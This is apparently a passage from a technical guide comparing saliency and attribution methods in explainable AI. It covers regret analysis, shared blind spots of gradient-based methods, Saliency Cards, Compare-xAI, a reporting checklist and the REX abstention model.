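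Random maps show how much of a score comes from chance. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, a guide for climate scientists ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), convert each score $q$ into a skill score. When a perfect score is 1 and a random map gets $q_r$, the skill is

$$S = \frac{q - q_r}{1 - q_r}.$$

In Katakam's interaction table, six of the 20 features matter, so a random order has a top-$k$ precision of 0.30 on average. LIME's precision of 0.367 therefore corresponds to a skill of 0.10, compared with 0.32 for AGOP-IxG, the filtered version of input times gradient. On the linear table, LIME's skill is 0.89. A trivial map that ignores the model can be a stricter baseline than a random order. For a table, it might score each feature by its distance from the average.

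### How much does selection gain?

Katakam's scores are enough to test whether choosing by scenario is worthwhile. With LIME and SHAP as the only candidates, LIME has the higher top-$k$ precision on the linear table and SHAP on the other two. Picking the better one each time gives an average of

$$\frac{0.915 + 0.515 + 0.478}{3} = 0.636,$$

compared with 0.598 for always using SHAP. Once AGOP-IxG joins the candidates, the best choice in each scenario averages 0.650, and always using AGOP-IxG averages 0.643. The gain from selection shrinks from 0.038 to 0.007, even though three different methods now come first in the three scenarios. The lack of a universal winner is therefore not enough to make selection worthwhile. A method that comes a close second everywhere can make it almost pointless.

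Regret measures this directly. The table shows how far each method falls short of the best one in each scenario.

| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Interaction | Largest regret | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.643 |
| SHAP | 0.114 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.114 | 0.598 |
| LIME | 0 | 0.092 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.568 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.230 | 0.074 | 0.058 | 0.230 | 0.530 |
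| Input × gradient | 0.272 | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.272 | 0.517 |

Even the gain of 0.007 may be noise. Almost all of it comes from LIME's lead of 0.020 on the linear table, where the two leading methods' scores had standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05 across runs. If two equally good methods varied that much independently, their averages over four runs would typically differ by about 0.026. Picking the higher score for each task makes such chance differences look like a benefit of selection. It would be fairer to choose the method using some runs and score it on others.

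The figures for selection also assume that the user always identifies the scenario correctly. Suppose a user isn't sure whether the task is linear, and considers nonlinear and interaction structures equally likely if it isn't. Choosing LIME over SHAP then improves expected precision only if the probability of a linear task is above 47%. For choosing LIME over AGOP-IxG, the threshold is 86%, because LIME's advantage on linear tasks is much smaller than its disadvantage on the others.

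Choosing a method matters more when AGOP-IxG, the good default, isn't available. It needs gradients, so it can't explain a tree-based model such as XGBoost, and an XGBoost user might have to choose between LIME and a version of SHAP. Katakam tested only one type of neural network, so his scores wouldn't show which is better for XGBoost. He also scored only the rows that the network classified correctly, about 840 of 1,000 in the interaction table. A developer who wants to understand a model's mistakes would need a separate comparison on the misclassified rows.

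### Does the choice require the answer in advance?

Choosing a method by signal structure looks circular, because the user has to know how the model combines its features to decide which scenario resembles the task. A user who already knew that might not need a saliency map, which is supposed to reveal what the model relies on.

Domain knowledge can partly guide the choice of method, because the user may know what kind of signal to expect without knowing where it is. A radiologist knows that a fracture takes up a small part of an X-ray, but not which part of the next one. That is enough to give more weight to scenarios with a small signal whose position varies. But the model may have learned something other than fractures. For example, it may use a slight difference in brightness between two hospitals' scanners, which is a signal that covers the whole image. Domain knowledge is therefore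 least reliable when someone uses a saliency map to look for unexpected shortcuts.

Sarpong and Commey describe a test for shortcuts in text that has the same limit. The developer plants a word that gives away the label, confirms that the trained model uses it, and checks whether a saliency method ranks it near the top. The result applies only if the planted shortcut resembles the one the developer is worried about.

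Bommer and colleagues ran into this problem with networks that estimate the decade from a map of the year's temperatures, using simulated climate data from 1920 to 2080. Part of the North Atlantic cools in these simulations, and earlier work had found that the region helped a similar network, so they marked it as the correct answer for one of their tests. Every saliency method had low skill, at most 0.33. The saliency maps might have been wrong, or the networks might have relied on other regions. Bommer and colleagues suspect that they chose the size or location of the region badly.

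The user can partly avoid this circularity by measuring the structure of the real model. With 20 features, this takes 211 model evaluations: one on the original input, 20 with a single feature set to its baseline, and 190 with a pair of features set to their baselines. If the drop in output for every pair is close to the sum of the two single-feature drops, pairs of features hardly interact at that input, and the interaction scenario becomes less relevant. This check can miss effects that need three or more features, and it is impractical for the individual pixels of an image.

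Another option is to choose the method whose largest regret across the possible structures is smallest. This requires a list of those structures but no knowledge of which one is present. In the table, that method is AGOP-IxG, whose largest regret is 0.020. However, this choice limits regret only in the listed scenarios, and none of the three tables contains a rare but decisive feature, which AGOP-IxG's filter can suppress.

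The rule can also reverse its ranking of two methods when a third is added, because regret depends on which methods are in the comparison. If LIME and SHAP are the only candidates, their largest regrets are 0.111 and 0.114, so LIME ranks slightly higher. Adding AGOP-IxG raises LIME's largest regret to 0.154 and leaves SHAP's at 0.114, so SHAP ranks higher, although neither method's scores have changed. SHAP also has a higher average score than LIME and beats it in two of the three scenarios. It makes sense to look at average scores and individual regrets as well, especially when the largest regrets are this close.

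### When several methods agree

Running several methods avoids the need to choose one, and their agreement would be good evidence if they made independent mistakes. If each of three methods wrongly dismissed an important feature 20% of the time, independently of the others, all three would do so in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 20% if they were really the same calculation.

Some methods perform nearly the same calculation, such as input times gradient and LRP-z, the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation. Sarpong and Commey note that one version of DeepLIFT approaches Integrated Gradients as the steps between baseline and input become small. A vote among these four methods could therefore provide little more information than a vote between two.

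Even methods with different formulas can share a blind spot. Consider the model

$$f = 1 - x_1^2 + 0.2\,x_2$$

at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a baseline of zeros. The gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and the Shapley value all give $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 0.2. But if $x_1$ rises to 1, the output falls from 1.2 to 0.2. Six methods agree, and a reader who takes the zero to mean that the model ignores $x_1$ would be wrong. The climate maps carry the same risk, because their inputs are zero wherever a location is at its average temperature.

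Averaging the scores of several saliency methods doesn't remove an error that the methods share. Where their errors differ, averaging can hide a correct answer as well as a mistake. For example, the consensus score for graphs helped with two breast cancer genes and hurt with two others.

Disagreement between two methods can be more informative once the user has ruled out trivial causes. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. The next steps are to compare their baselines and their definitions of an absent feature, and to rerun each method with more samples or steps to estimate its error. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

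Running several methods is also a good way to find features to test. Taking the top five features from each of three methods gives at most 15. Removing each one and each pair takes at most 121 evaluations, including one for the original input. These tests provide evidence about the model, so the user doesn't have to rely on how many methods agree. The user should also test a few features that every method ranked low, in case all the methods missed something important.

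### Existing aids and the evidence for them

Saliency Cards are standard summaries of saliency methods, similar to a product's data sheet. Boggust and colleagues based them on 25 papers about methods and 33 evaluations. Each card covers ten attributes, in three groups:

- **How the method works:** whether it gives the same result every time, how much depends on its settings, whether it needs access to the model's internals, how much computing it takes, and how easy its scores are to interpret.
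- **How it responds to changes:** whether the map changes appropriately when the input, the target class or the model changes.
- **How people see the map:** whether it highlights only a few features, and whether what stands out visually really has the highest scores.

The interviewees had very different needs. The computational biologist worked with long protein sequences and wanted only a few highlighted features, because colleagues had to check them by hand. A developer of saliency methods wanted many, because a short list might leave out a false clue that the model had learned. A radiologist who had never used saliency methods was uncomfortable with maps that change from one run to the next.

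Users chose a method with the cards in a few minutes and could explain their priorities. The study had only nine participants, four from the researchers' professional network, and no comparison group. It also didn't test whether the chosen methods were more faithful or led to better decisions. The cards make the choice easier to justify, but nobody has shown that they make it more accurate. One participant wanted to see "the metrics on that specific use case," not just general test results, and a simulation of the task would provide them.

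The climate guide comes closer to this, because it scores methods on the user's own network. The user decides which properties matter, measures each method's skill on them, and chooses by score or rank. In their temperature-map example, Bommer and colleagues wanted explanations that were stable, concise and faithful, and that changed when they randomised the network's weights. For a fully connected network, all the methods were similarly stable, with skill scores of 0.85 to 0.93. Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP-z were the most faithful, while the plain gradient and its variants responded more strongly to the randomised weights.

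Bommer and colleagues chose LRP-z and suggested adding SmoothGrad for another view of the same decision. LRP-z is equivalent to input times gradient, so the choice was partly between two names for the same method. They acknowledge that the faithfulness tests favour methods designed to measure contributions, because the tests measure contributions too. Some rankings also changed with the network. A version of LRP that counts only positive contributions was best at locating the North Atlantic for the fully connected network but second worst for a convolutional one.

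The guide doesn't include a targeted check of the final map. For the year 2068, LRP-z suggested that the network relied heavily on the North Atlantic, but DeepSHAP gave scores of the opposite sign in parts of that region. Replacing the cooler patch there with average temperatures and rerunning the network would show directly whether the predicted decade depends on that patch.

*Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) combines 22 tests of more than 16 methods into an overall score for users who want one number. The tests check for patterns instead of exact attributions. In one, a model's output is 80 if a patient has both a cough and a fever, plus 10 for the cough, so the cough should score higher. With both symptoms present and a baseline of zeros, occlusion gives 90 for the cough and 80 for the fever, while the Shapley value gives 50 and 40, so both methods pass. Belaid and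 colleagues deliberately left out tests in which opposite explanations could both be correct. This makes the results less arbitrary, but they don't help a user whose choice depends on one of those disputed cases.

No method passed every test, and half had overall scores between 0.70 and 0.85. Small differences in that range mean little, because the benchmark runs each test once with default settings, and methods that support fewer kinds of model are run on fewer tests. A method's scores in its best and worst categories differed by about 72 percentage points on average, so the overall score can hide a serious weakness. The detailed results are a better guide for a user who knows which failure would matter most.

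Another approach is to use results from similar data. *VirtualXAI* (2025) compares a new dataset with those in its collection on properties such as the number of columns, their distributions and the subject area, then recommends the methods that scored well on the closest matches. These properties may not be enough to identify the signal structure. Katakam's three tables match in size and scale, yet LIME ranks first on one and last on the other two.

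Practical limits can matter as much as accuracy. In *Explainability Solution Space*, Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) considered a bank that screens about 4.2 million card payments a day and has 200 milliseconds to screen and explain each one. They rated five kinds of explanation from 1 to 5 on properties such as fidelity and ease of understanding, then weighted the ratings by the needs of regulators, staff and developers. They recommend SHAP for every payment, examples of what would have changed the decision for disputed cases, and a weekly summary of the model's rules.

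This plan is sensible, but its ratings come from the literature and judgement, not from measurements on the bank's model. Before speed is counted, SHAP scores 3.82, nearly the same as the 3.80 for counterfactual examples. Lowering SHAP's rating for ease of understanding by one point would reduce its score to 3.56, level with LIME's. SHAP's advantage comes mainly from speed, which the bank could easily measure.

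### Reporting the choice, or giving no explanation

Whatever the user chooses, another person should be able to reproduce the attribution. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for this:

1. the model and the exact output being explained
2. what counts as a feature, and how the map displays the scores
3. the baseline
4. what it means for a feature to be absent
5. the path or the sampling scheme
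6. which axioms the method satisfies
7. the number of samples or steps, and the remaining error
8. whether the map changes when the model or the training labels are randomised
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known weaknesses that apply to the case

One of the checklist's two worked examples explains an image classifier with Integrated Gradients. It gives the path as a straight line with 200 steps and, under the seventh item, puts the error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. The other example, about loans, has a warning in its last entry that income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated. Each example fits in a single paragraph, so filling in the checklist takes little extra writing.

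Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and they don't test whether it improves research. None of the ten items covers how the user chose the method or which others they tried, so someone could run five methods, publish the most convincing map and still complete every item. Adding the candidate methods, the scenarios and the reason for the choice to the checklist would fix this.

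Sometimes the best choice is to give no explanation. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) trained a second model, REX, to recognise poor explanations. REX uses the attribution together with measures of its faithfulness and stability. If the predicted quality is too low, the system withholds both the explanation and the prediction, and a person decides the case.

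REX was tested on how often it rates a good explanation above a poor one, with 0.5 being chance. It scored between 0.67 and 0.99 on five datasets with simulated judgements of quality. On real ratings of 1,050 explanations of a model that predicts whether a football shot will score, REX reached only 0.64, but the other approaches did worse, at 0.39 to 0.53. The confidence of the prediction scored 0.46 on that test, so a confident prediction is no sign of a good explanation. On a dataset about sleep, confidence scored 0.24, meaning that more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations.

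REX needs people to label explanations first, and a "poor" label can mean either that the explanation is unfaithful or that the model is faulty. In three of the simulated datasets, an explanation counted as poor if it gave high scores to features the model should not use, either because using them would be unfair or because they were false clues. An explanation could therefore count as poor even if it correctly showed that the model relied on such a feature. Sending such cases to a person is reasonable, but the model's developers should also examine the rejected explanations, since these may include the clearest evidence that the model needs fixing.
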